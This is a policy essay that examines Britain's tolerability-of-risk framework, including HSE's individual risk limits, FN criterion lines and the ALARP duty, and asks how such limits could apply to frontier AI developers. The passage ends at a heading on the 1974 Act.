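# Tolerability of Risk and the ALARP Duty as a Model for Frontier AI Safety

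## The three regions of risk and the British limits

No safeguard removes a danger completely, so whoever runs or licenses a hazardous technology has to decide how much risk may remain. British safety regulators use the tolerability of risk framework, which sorts industrial risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and broadly acceptable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, developed the framework for nuclear power and first published it in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), known as R2P2, extended it to every kind of work.

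Developers of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, face the same decision whenever they train or release a model. They can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its output and monitor how customers use it. Each measure lowers the risk without eliminating it. The risk that remains with all the safeguards in place is the *residual risk*, and *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) warns against calling it acceptable merely because some of it is inevitable. Misalignment here means an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. The paper argues that a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects stay contained and are easy to repair, but that a low probability does not make a catastrophe tolerable.

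AI companies mostly set risk limits indirectly, through *capability thresholds*. Once a model reaches a stated capability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, it gets stricter safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with the British nuclear industry, whose limits are stated as a yearly chance of death. A capability threshold uses what the model can do as a stand-in for risk and leaves out how likely and how severe the harm would be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found no developer that had set an explicit *risk tolerance* (a level of risk it committed not to exceed) in terms of probability and severity. Late in the same year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 4% on this part of its safety policy. The company had promised to reduce risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable"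 level, and it alone would decide what those words meant.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes ALARP reasoning as a remedy. A developer could deploy a system with some risk remaining if the sacrifice needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In Britain, though, this reasoning applies only below an upper limit, above which regulators treat a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity. Anyone who wants to borrow ALARP for AI therefore needs to look at the rest of the British scheme too.

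### Hazard and risk

HSE defines a hazard as a thing's potential to do harm, such as the flammability of a stored liquid, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone in a stated way. A model's knowledge of how to culture a dangerous virus would count as a hazard. The risk depends on who can access that knowledge, what else they would need and what obstacles they would face. Unlike the British figures, which limit a risk, a capability threshold responds to a hazard.

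HSE's nuclear document strictly defines risk as the probability that a specified harmful event happens in a specified period, or as the result of a specified situation. A figure such as "one in ten thousand" therefore means nothing until we know what the harm is, who faces it, and over how long. Most of the figures below are for *individual risk*, the probability that one particular person dies in a year.

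### Where the framework came from

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public from nuclear power stations. He said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public had too little information to form one. HSE describes this attitude as new. Until then people had tended to leave judgments about the size of industrial risks to experts, many of whom thought the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for anyone else to understand. Others said openly that public discussion only provoked objections to things that did not really bother people.

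HSE published the first version in February 1988 and all the comments it received that November. Michael Barnes QC then considered the document at a second inquiry, which examined the case for a new station at Hinkley Point in Somerset. His report largely accepted HSE's account but proposed some tighter figures, and HSE responded to them in its revised edition of 1992. HSE described the risks and how it controlled them, but left it to Parliament and the public to weigh those risks against the benefits of nuclear power.

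HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (R2P2) followed in 2001, after public alarm over BSE ("mad cow disease"), railway safety and food had strengthened the call for openness. HSE received more than 150 responses to the draft and reported that none had identified an area where the criteria would create difficulties. The document explains how HSE reaches its own decisions. It is not a manual for the *duty-holder*, the person or company legally responsible for controlling a risk, as HSE tells the average duty-holder on the document's current web page.

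The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear safety, keeps the three regions central to its work in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), but they are under review. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed an overly conservative, process-driven culture for disproportionate decisions, and recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. Ministers replied, in a statement on the UK Parliament website, that they would convene an independent panel on how the nuclear sector interprets the framework. A summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, gave the panel's deadline as June 2026. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for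 British Progress, a think tank, had found some key clarifications of risk definitions more than 90 days late. ONR is also rewriting its Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance that contains its numerical targets, and expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). Some of the nuclear figures may therefore change.

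### What each region demands

The scheme depends on a distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it. In HSE's usage, accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is". Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. R2P2 adds that it is society as a whole that tolerates the risk. Not every individual would agree to it, and the people who bear it may not be those who benefit. HSE's example is a dam, which endangers the people just below it but serves others who live further away.

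The British framework distinguishes tolerable risk from acceptable risk, while the European Union's AI Act uses only the word "acceptable". As *Acceptable Misalignment* notes, the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the residual risk "is judged acceptable". A British operator in the middle region can claim only that its risk is tolerable, which means it may carry on but must keep looking for improvements.

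A risk in the unacceptable region rules out the activity, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can modify the activity enough to bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to continue it. HSE wrote in its nuclear document that, for the more serious risks, employers must meet some requirements even if doing so puts them out of business. As an example of an exception, ONR recognises that an operator cannot simply shut down some storage facilities that contain a large hazard, because the hazard would remain. It will permit operation above its limits only if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk in the short term, and it then expects a clear plan for the longer term. The closest equivalent in AI is probably a model whose weights, the numbers that make it up, are already on thousands of private computers, because its developer cannot withdraw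 it as it could a hosted model.

Risks in the tolerable region come with conditions. The duty-holder must assess them using the best available scientific evidence or, where evidence is lacking, the best scientific advice. It must reduce them until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and review them periodically, since new knowledge or a new technique may make further reduction practicable. According to ONR, most nuclear activities fall in this region, so the quality of the operator's ALARP case matters more in practice than the position of either boundary.

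In the broadly acceptable region, the regulator will not usually press for further risk reduction. ONR only checks that the risk is as low as the operator claims. The operator must still reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, because that legal duty applies at every level of risk. No law requires a risk to be "tolerable" or "broadly acceptable"; these are policy categories that help inspectors decide where to spend their time and how hard to push. A few of ONR's limits, on radiation doses, are legally binding in their own right. An AI regulator that copied the three regions without the underlying duty would have little more than a way of setting priorities.

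### Three criteria and what is wrong with each

R2P2 explains this composite design by observing that regulators of health, safety and the environment tend to use one of three "pure" criteria or build new ones from them.

An *equity-based* criterion starts from the premise that every person has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, it sets a maximum risk to which nobody may be exposed. HSE objects that regulators using it often base decisions on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, and so systematically overestimate risks, alarm the public and buy safety at disproportionate cost.

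Under a *utility-based* criterion, the regulator compares the monetary value of a safety measure's benefit with its cost, and can deliberately tilt the comparison towards safety. HSE is concerned that this comparison doesn't capture the view, held by some people, that certain hazards are morally wrong to entertain at all. It is also concerned that the criterion puts no upper bound on risk, so a risk remains, however high, if the safeguard costs too much. HSE believes that society refuses some risks because the harm is too likely, and others because the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood. The second group matters a good deal for AI, where the feared outcomes include the deaths of very large numbers of people.

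An operator meets the *technology-based* criterion simply by using state-of-the-art controls. HSE objects that this criterion often ignores the balance of costs and benefits. Applied literally, it would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

The three regions combine the criteria of equity, utility and technology. Equity governs the top region, where the limit protects each person regardless of what others gain. Utility carries the most weight in the middle and bottom regions. Technology supplements both throughout, since HSE expects controls to meet at least the standard of relevant good practice whatever the risk estimate.

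By these criteria, a policy built on capability thresholds looks mostly technology-based, because the company applies the safeguards on its list when the model reaches the threshold. HSE worried that such a rule would demand too much. For frontier AI the opposite failure seems at least as likely, since the best available safeguards might still leave a risk that nobody should have to bear. A technology-based rule can't require better safeguards if none exist, and a utility test would allow the risk because reducing it would be too expensive, so only the equity criterion gives a reason to stop.

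### How HSE arrived at its figures

To set its limits, HSE began with the risks that people in Britain already ran and asked which of them they put up with, rather than deriving the limits from a theory of what a life is worth.

| Yearly chance of death | HSE's use of the figure | Familiar risk of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Most that a worker should have to tolerate | Work in the high-risk groups of industries such as mining |
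| 1 in 10,000 | Most that a member of the public should have to tolerate from one large plant | Death in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | Accident at work in the very safest parts of industry |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Upper edge of the broadly acceptable region | Gas fire or explosion at home |

HSE began with the limit for workers. Looking across British industry, it judged that a yearly risk of around 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted. Offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofers faced about that risk. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced more. HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made the level hard to estimate, but it set the limit at 1 in 1,000. It considered this risk just about tolerable for a sizeable group of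 workers for most of a career, and anything higher unacceptable except in a few unusual occupations.

The step from "accepted" to "tolerable" is open to question. Miners took the risk for the pay, perhaps with few other jobs to choose from, so their doing the work does not show that the risk was fair to ask of them. The method does at least have a visible starting point that anyone can check and dispute.

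Barnes wanted a stricter test for workers, an average risk of no more than 1 in 5,000 across a plant. HSE rejected this as a standard of tolerability because an average depends on who is counted. Including temporary staff, or people who never go near radiation, changes the figure without making anyone safer. HSE thought the average was a useful check for managers but left the limit unchanged.

HSE reasoned that if the maximum tolerable risk for a worker is 1 in 1,000, the maximum for any member of the public from any single large hazardous plant should be at least ten times lower, or 1 in 10,000. The factor of ten is a round number chosen by judgement, and it reflects the observation that people accept much less risk when others impose it than when they take it for themselves. HSE then compared this limit with everyday risks. It matched the average chance of dying on the roads and was much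 lower than the general chance of contracting a fatal cancer, which HSE put at 1 in 300 a year.

Here too Barnes proposed a tighter limit, 1 in 100,000 a year for members of the public. HSE understood him to mean the level that would make the Hinkley Point proposal acceptable, not one that every industrial plant in the country must achieve. So it kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for any large plant in any industry and adopted 1 in 100,000 as a *benchmark* for new nuclear stations, because it was measurable and a new station could broadly achieve it. A benchmark reflects what technology has made possible. New plants should generally meet it. Older plants need not, but their operators must still make whatever improvements are reasonably practicable. HSE expected most people living near a new station to face a risk at or near 1 in a million a year, some to be close to the benchmark and a handful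 to be slightly above it.

A benchmark may suit AI better than the limits do. HSE accepts that in some fields the benchmark will be a written standard or a set of design targets rather than a risk figure, so long as it improves on its predecessor. An AI regulator could ask developers to give each generation of models better safeguards than the last without first agreeing on a probability of disaster, though it would still not know whether the resulting risk was tolerable.

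The lowest figure is a 1 in a million risk of death a year. HSE argued that a risk this low does not worry us or change our ordinary behaviour, provided it brings some benefit and comes with proper precautions. It is roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home. R2P2 compares it with the background risk of death, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime, so an extra 1 in a million raises a person's average yearly risk by one part in ten thousand.

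### How firmly the limits hold

HSE calls its figures guidelines, to be interpreted with common sense and adapted where society's concerns require it, and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the fatality rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, 1 in 21,438 in construction, and 1 in 388,565 in the service sector. All are far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. But these are averages over whole industries, so HSE's objection to Barnes's average applies to them too. A small group of roofers could face a much higher risk than construction workers in general.

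The gap exists partly because HSE derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. It also exists because the public often objects long before any individual's risk gets near the limit. Gas in the home killed about 1 person in 1,510,000 a year in the late 1990s, which is below even the broadly acceptable line. HSE took enforcement action despite this low average, because some of the deaths occurred where landlords had skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, in danger.

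R2P2 offers numerical criteria only for very limited categories of risk, chiefly those of death, so it has no number for fraud, lost privacy or political manipulation by AI. ONR also does not use the framework for security decisions. It considers deliberate attacks, which an intelligent adversary can plan, unsuited to the numerical estimates it makes for many safety matters. Much of what people fear from frontier AI, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers, looks more like these attacks than like an accident such as a burst pipe.

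Even for accidental deaths, the individual limit does not carry over easily to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the nuclear figures as risks per "plant-year", which a reader could mistake for the chance that a plant has a fatal accident, but HSE's 1 in 10,000 is the yearly chance that one particular person dies because of the plant. Regulators usually work it out for a hypothetical person at greatest risk, such as somebody living at the site boundary, and nearly everyone else is safer. An AI model has no site boundary, and if it helped somebody start a pandemic, people on the other side of the world could be in as much danger as its users.

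The limit also applies to each plant separately. Few people live beside ten hazardous plants, but ten AI developers could each put everyone at risk, and ten separate risks of 1 in 10,000 add up to about 1 in 1,000, which HSE would allow only for workers in dangerous jobs. Judging a model by its *marginal risk*, the difference it makes compared with some baseline, could make this worse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers choose their baselines inconsistently. HSE counts all the risk that a plant adds, but a developer whose baseline already includes its rivals' models counts only the latest increment. Many small increments can each pass that test even as the total risk rises.

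The largest difference is the number of people exposed. When HSE wrote, road accidents killed over 5,000 people a year in Britain, an average annual risk of about 1 in 10,000 per person. Only a few people around a power station could ever be exposed to that level of risk. An AI system that exposed everyone to it would comply with the individual limit but could still kill as many people each year as traffic did, perhaps all of them in a single event. Because the individual limit doesn't cap total deaths, HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

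## Limits on large accidents: FN curves

Suppose an AI system has a yearly chance *p* of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's own risk is then also *p*, the same as if the system could kill only that person. If *p* is just under 1 in 10,000, the system meets HSE's limit on individual risk to the public. But 8.2 billion people share that risk, so the expected number of deaths is about 820,000 a year, and the chance of extinction over a century is about 1%. At 1 in a million a year, the risk would count as broadly acceptable, with 8,200 expected deaths a year.

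An estimated chance of extinction from AI much above 1% this century still implies a yearly risk above the individual limit. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects failure limits from many branches of engineering, argues that people are too comfortable with extinction probabilities far higher than the limits that protect individual lives.

With ordinary products too, a small risk to each person can add up to many deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. If 1,000 people buy the car, it will kill about one person a century. If 10 million buy it, it will kill about 100 people a year, although the risk to each owner is the same. HSE met this problem when it advised on new buildings near chemical plants. A supermarket there adds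 very little to any one shopper's risk, but it is full of people, so a major accident at the plant could kill many of them.

HSE would have liked to measure this *societal risk* by adding up the consequences of a large accident (deaths, the emergency response, ruined land and plant, and social and political disruption) and multiplying the total by the accident's probability. In 1992 it wrote that there was no agreed way to value these consequences, so it used the probability that a given number of people die instead. This measure would not count the 1976 release of dioxins at Seveso in Italy, which caused no known deaths but may have damaged many people's health. It also would not count an AI system that left a country ungovernable without killing anybody.

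### How to draw the curve

An FN curve starts from a list of possible accidents, each with an estimated frequency and number of deaths. The analyst ranks them from the deadliest down and adds up the frequencies in that order, so that F is the combined frequency of all accidents that kill N people *or more*. Here is an invented chemical works with four possible accidents, with frequencies given per million years.

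| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) | Limit on F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas release | 200 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Small gas release | 50 | 180 | 220 | 200 |
| Explosion | 10 | 500 | 720 | 1,000 |
| Tank fire | 3 | 1,000 | 1,720 | 3,333 |

The works fails the limit at 50 deaths. The small gas release would pass on its own, but the large one also kills at least 50 people, and their combined frequency is too high. Many companies instead use a *risk matrix*, a grid of likelihood against severity. TU Delft points out that a matrix doesn't generally combine the effects of several possible events. An AI developer that put biological weapons in one box and cyberattacks in another could find each box satisfactory even though the total risk was too high.

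The limits in the last column come from a *criterion line*:

F = C / N^a

C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and *a* sets how fast the tolerable frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. Analysts plot both axes on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the value by ten, so the formula becomes a straight line with a slope of -a. The table uses C = 0.01 a year and a = 1. An FN curve passes if it stays on or below the line at every N. A regulator can also add a cut-off, such as a number of deaths beyond which it will not accept any frequency.

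Dam regulators use these charts too. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a hydropower journal, they are the most common criteria among authorities that explicitly consider risk in dam safety decisions. The US Bureau of Reclamation uses a variant, the f-N chart, where by the usual convention the small *f* stands for the frequency of a single event, not the running total. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* summarises the Bureau's guidelines as lines that include a slope of -1, and quotes a statement that ALARP now applies anywhere on the chart. So a dam owner whose risk is below the line still has to look for improvements, as a British operator does.

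### Canvey Island and the Thames Barrier

The British line comes from a survey of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. After safety improvements there, HSE calculated that the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

HSE also looked at the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding. Its specification required the chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000 a year, the same as the predicted chance of an air crash in the UK killing 500 or more people. From these rough comparisons, HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the highest risk of a major disaster that society would tolerate when it had little choice, and that society aimed for 1 in 5,000 if possible. Where society did have a choice, as with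 nuclear power, it might reasonably demand a lower risk still. Advanced AI looks more like nuclear power than tidal flooding in this respect, because people can choose whether to build it.

The frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year has stayed the same while the number of deaths attached to it has fallen. The main text of HSE's 1992 document attached it to 1,500 casualties, and a study of the transport of dangerous substances, summarised in an appendix, attached it to 500 deaths. Nine years later, in R2P2, HSE proposed that a risk of 50 or more deaths in a single event should count as intolerable if its frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. "Casualties" may include the injured, which would explain some of the drop from 1,500 to 500. HSE gives no reason for the drop from 500 to 50 where it states the criterion, and it still cites Canvey as the basis.

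The change makes the limit ten times stricter. In the early 1990s HSE proposed that fire or explosion should breach an offshore platform's refuge less than once in 1,000 years. If such a breach killed all 100 people on a platform, a frequency of once in 1,000 years would lie exactly on a line of slope -1 through the older point of 500 deaths. A line of the same slope through the R2P2 point would allow only a tenth of that frequency.

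The anchor is therefore a political judgement about one stretch of the Thames estuary, and HSE was fairly open about how widely it applied. It called FN curves a helpful tool "in the absence of much else". It warned that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations, and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also had no agreed way to weigh a child's death against an elderly person's, or to allow for the fear of irreversible harm to future generations. An AI model resembles a chemical works even less than a dam does, and irreversible harm is one of the main things people fear from AI.

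### How steep the line should be

R2P2 gives only one point on the limit line, so drawing the line also requires a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations), written for inspectors of sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, assumed a slope of -1. With that slope, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The guidance put the edge of the broadly acceptable region at frequencies a hundred times lower than the limit line.

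The Dutch line for industrial sites is much steeper. As TU Delft describes it, C is 0.001 and the slope is -2, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. At 50 deaths, the Dutch line allows a frequency of 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure. The line is a reference rather than a ban, and the authorities have to justify the risk from every site, whether or not it exceeds the line.

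The case for the steeper slope is that people seem to mind one accident with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 accidents with one death each. HSE wrote in 1992 that a large accident raises questions of responsibility and public accountability in a way that scattered deaths do not. But *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reported a later literature review for HSE that found little evidence of aversion to multiple deaths as such. People reacted instead to how dreadful the accident was, to whether they could blame a company or the government, and to what they inferred from it about future dangers. A second study found some support for giving large accidents more weight in the final decision, but concluded that the extra weight should stay out of the numerical estimate.

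If that is right, it supports lowering the FN line for AI more than making it steeper, because even a small AI accident could be frightening, easy to blame on a company and a sign of worse to come.

*F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides by the engineering consultant Høj, translates the slope into money. If preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of -2 implies that an accident with 1,000 deaths does about 7 trillion francs of harm, while world output is less than 100 trillion a year. Høj recommends that analysts estimate the indirect consequences of a large accident explicitly instead of hiding them in the slope. An accident that wrecked an economy might well do far more harm than its death toll suggests, but analysts would then have to justify their estimate of that harm.

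### Extending the line to AI

HSE did not intend its criterion to cover the numbers of deaths that people fear from AI. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) draws the line for chemical sites from 1 death to 1,000. The table below extends the line much further, only to show what the rule would imply if it were applied to AI unchanged. C is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01.

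| Deaths in one event | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch line, 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million billion |
| 8.2 billion | about 1.2 in a trillion | about 1.5 in 100 billion trillion |

On the British line, the highest tolerable frequency of extinction is about once in 820 billion years, or roughly sixty times the age of the universe. This limit is 82 million times stricter than the limit on individual risk.

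The British limit on extinction includes no extra weight for extinction and is tiny only because the number of people is so large. The British line allows accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people to happen ten times as often as those that kill between 100 and 1,000, but on average they kill a tenth as many, so the expected deaths in the two bands are equal. Each tenfold band adds about 0.023 expected deaths a year (C times the natural logarithm of 10), or one death in 43 years, however far the line is extended. On the Dutch line, each band adds a tenth of the expected deaths of the band before it.

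The choice of slope matters far more at this scale than at a chemical works. The British limit is looser than the Dutch one by a factor of 10N, which is 500 at 50 deaths and 82 billion at 8.2 billion deaths. HSE's tenfold change of anchor matters little by comparison. Research on how the public reacts to factory fires and train crashes could hardly settle a difference as large as the one between the two slopes.

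A regulator could instead set a limit for accidents that fall short of extinction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which mentions FN diagrams among the existing kinds of limit, allows for ranges such as 10,000 to 100,000 deaths in place of exact numbers. The British line would permit an accident with 10,000 or more deaths once in a million years. HSE never intended the line to cover accidents that large, and somebody would still have to estimate the frequency, but the extrapolation is much shorter than for extinction.

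### The charge of incoherence

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that criterion lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. The verdict depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Høj shows that two sites can both be just tolerable even though one has 7.5 times as many expected deaths as the other. With C at 0.01, a site with one possible accident that lies exactly on the line has 0.01 expected deaths a year, while a site whose curve touches the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000 has 0.075.

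The inconsistency is more serious. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, take the line F = 1/N and two systems. One has an accident with 10 deaths every 10 years, the other an accident with 100 deaths every 100 years. Each is exactly on the line. Put them together, give the pair both allowances (2/N), and the result ought to be exactly on the line as well. Instead:

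- Accidents with 10 or more deaths now happen 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2.
- Accidents with 100 or more deaths happen 0.01 times a year, against a limit of 0.02.

The pair uses only 55% of its allowance, although neither system has become safer. If both frequencies rise by half, each system becomes intolerable when judged separately, but the pair still passes, with 0.165 against a limit of 0.2 and 0.015 against a limit of 0.02.

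This doesn't happen with expected deaths, because they add up. Each original system has one expected death a year, and the pair has two. Evans and Verlander therefore recommend that regulators minimise the expected *disutility* of accidents, meaning the average harm they cause.

O'Donnell, writing from inside HSE, acknowledged the objection but regarded FN curves as the generally accepted way to present societal risk, and cited a 1998 note by I. L. Hirst as having considered it. In O'Donnell's scheme, the line is a guideline for a first look at the curve. The curve also shows whether most of the danger comes from frequent small accidents or rare large ones, which a single total would hide. But HSE moved towards its critics on how to judge the risk, telling inspectors to let expected deaths, which it called "potential loss of life", guide their judgements on ALARP. It derived an upper boundary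 of 75,000 for this measure from the R2P2 point, but printed no unit. If the unit is deaths per million years, the boundary is 0.075 deaths a year, the same total that Høj found for a curve lying along the whole line.

The feature that Evans and Verlander dislike also has an advantage. If the only limit were on expected deaths, a developer could prevent many small harms and use the reduction in expected deaths to justify a slightly higher chance of catastrophe. A line that applies at every N rules out this trade. Giving large accidents extra weight in the disutility could also discourage it, but the regulator would then have to decide how much extra weight to give, and would face the same argument as over the slope.

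The choice between the two methods affects the extinction limit much less than the slope does. A cap of 0.075 expected deaths a year would allow an extinction risk of about 9 in a trillion a year, instead of 1.2 in a trillion. The incoherence could cause bigger problems in deciding what counts as a single system. If pooling their risk assessments allows companies more risk, they have a reason to pool them even if doing so makes no one safer.

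### One plant or the whole industry

R2P2 sets its limit for a "single major industrial activity", meaning any activity that the assessor treats as a whole. HSE's examples are all the chemical units that one company controls within a site boundary, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. A country with many such activities can therefore face a total risk many times the limit.

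For nuclear power, HSE first considered the combined risk from all the reactors in a programme, because an accident could happen at any of them. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from any of the reactors in a modern programme, would be just tolerable. By 1992 it estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together had about the same chance of killing some hundreds of people as Canvey Island did. That works out at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 a year for each reactor.

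But HSE no longer thought it could fix a maximum for the programme, because nobody knew how safe future designs would be, competing companies might propose the stations, and decisions would come one at a time. It therefore applied a limit to each plant and left the total to a broad judgement that took account of the benefits. Its estimates also excluded the French reactors, some of which could in principle have an accident that affected southern Britain.

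Dutch engineers worked from the top down. In the method that TU Delft describes, a national advisory committee on flood defences set a limit for an activity across the whole country. The average number of deaths a year, plus three times the standard deviation (a measure of how much the toll varies from year to year), must not exceed a fixed number. That number depends on how voluntary the risk is and how much benefit it brings. The engineers then divided the national allowance among the sites:

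C = (100β / (k√n))²

Here β is the factor for voluntariness and benefit, k is the three from the national rule, and n is the number of independent sites. With β = 0.03 and n = 1,000, C is 0.001, the value in the Dutch industrial line. Doubling the number of sites halves each site's allowance.

The British transport study took an intermediate approach. It multiplied the risk per tonne of dangerous substances at Canvey by the tonnage handled in all of Britain to get a "national scrutiny level". The study did not settle whether a risk above this level was intolerable or only deserved a closer look. The method also doubles the permitted risk when the tonnage doubles. An AI limit per user or per query would have the same defect, and AI use is growing much faster than chemical freight did.

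For AI, the smallest workable unit is the model. Evaluators already test models one by one, but a company can release several a year while the old ones stay in service. A fresh allowance for each would let the total risk climb, as comparisons of marginal risk also can. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls that drift a "boiling frog" dynamic. HSE saw something similar in its planning work, where it had assessed over 5,000 proposals for building near hazardous sites in 15 years. Each would have added very little to the national risk, but together, uncontrolled, they would have added a lot.

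The developer is closer to what HSE intended. One company controls the security, monitoring and release decisions for all its models, much as one company controls all the tanks on a site, and the law can hold it responsible. The company would still have to divide its allowance among different dangers. Stanley and colleagues report a rule of thumb from the chemical industry, which they admit is crude, that cuts the target for any single accident scenario by a factor of ten to leave room for the others.

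When an accident could reach everyone, people are exposed to the combined risk from the whole industry, so only an industry-wide limit covers all of it. If ten developers shared the British line equally, each would be limited to an average of one accident with 1,000 or more deaths every million years. With the tenfold cut for other scenarios, the limit for each scenario would be one every 10 million years. Equal shares would be awkward because existing companies would have to reduce their risk whenever a new one entered. A national regulator would also face HSE's problem with the French reactors on a larger scale, since a disaster that began with a foreign model could kill people at home. Even so, an industry limit divided among developers seems the better starting point for worldwide harms, because limits on separate models or companies don't cap the total risk unless somebody also controls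 how many there are.

### A limit that HSE did not enforce

O'Donnell reports that when HSE estimated societal risk around Britain's major hazard sites, about 50 of some 1,400 exceeded the R2P2 criterion. HSE did not close these sites for exceeding it, and told its inspectors that the policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". It said operators should voluntarily adopt measures of low or reasonable cost, and could make bigger reductions later, when they replaced old plant. In the guidance, HSE also softened the name of the top region from "intolerable" to "uncomfortably high". Stanley and colleagues suggest this was probably because of the policy, and add that industry treats the two terms as equivalent.

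The policy was in tension with the law. According to Stanley and colleagues, an HSE advisory group concluded that an operator who ignores societal risk, where an accident could harm more than one person, may not have shown that it complies with its legal duties. A large majority of respondents to a 2007 HSE consultation wanted societal risk to count in both on-site safety and planning decisions. HSE hoped to put new arrangements in place in 2010 or 2011, but in 2018 Stanley and colleagues wrote that the government had still not decided how to implement them. The chemical industry had objected that strict criteria could put British firms at a disadvantage abroad, and AI companies could make the same argument.

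HSE has since withdrawn the guidance that stated the policy. The web page, last updated on 30 January 2026, has a withdrawal notice but lists no replacement, so it is unclear whether the policy still holds.

At a chemical site, people have partial protection even when regulators don't enforce the societal limit, because the individual limit protects those most at risk, who live nearby. When an AI system endangers everyone equally, nobody is more exposed than anyone else. A regulator that copied the old policy would enforce only the individual limit and rely on developers to meet the societal limit voluntarily. An extinction risk just below 1 in 10,000 a year can meet the individual limit.

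## The duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable

An operator who meets both limits must still fulfil the ALARP duty. The duty's test of gross disproportion comes from a court case about a death in a Welsh coal mine.

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side fell and killed him. The side had no timber supports, and its hard clay concealed a smooth, slippery flaw. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless this was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board, which owned the mine, argued that if it had to support this roadway it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much.

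The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The Board had to shore up only the roadways that needed it, and it had not tried to work out which those were. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". Before any accident happens, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if the two are in gross disproportion, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

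In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a safety measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs. Under Asquith's test, as HSE explains in *ALARP "at a glance"*, the duty-holder must adopt the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, so a measure can be compulsory even if its costs exceed its benefits. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost matters less as the risk grows. HSE concludes from this that the bias towards safety should be stronger for greater risks, though it admits that no authoritative case law settles the point.

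The court's answer to the "every roadway" argument is useful for AI too. A developer might find it too expensive to have a second model check every conversation for signs of weapons work, but could perhaps afford to check the small share that concerns dangerous viruses. HSE expects the same of companies with many sites. If a measure costs too much to apply across the whole system, they must still consider it where the risk is high or the cost is low.

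### The duty in the 1974 Act

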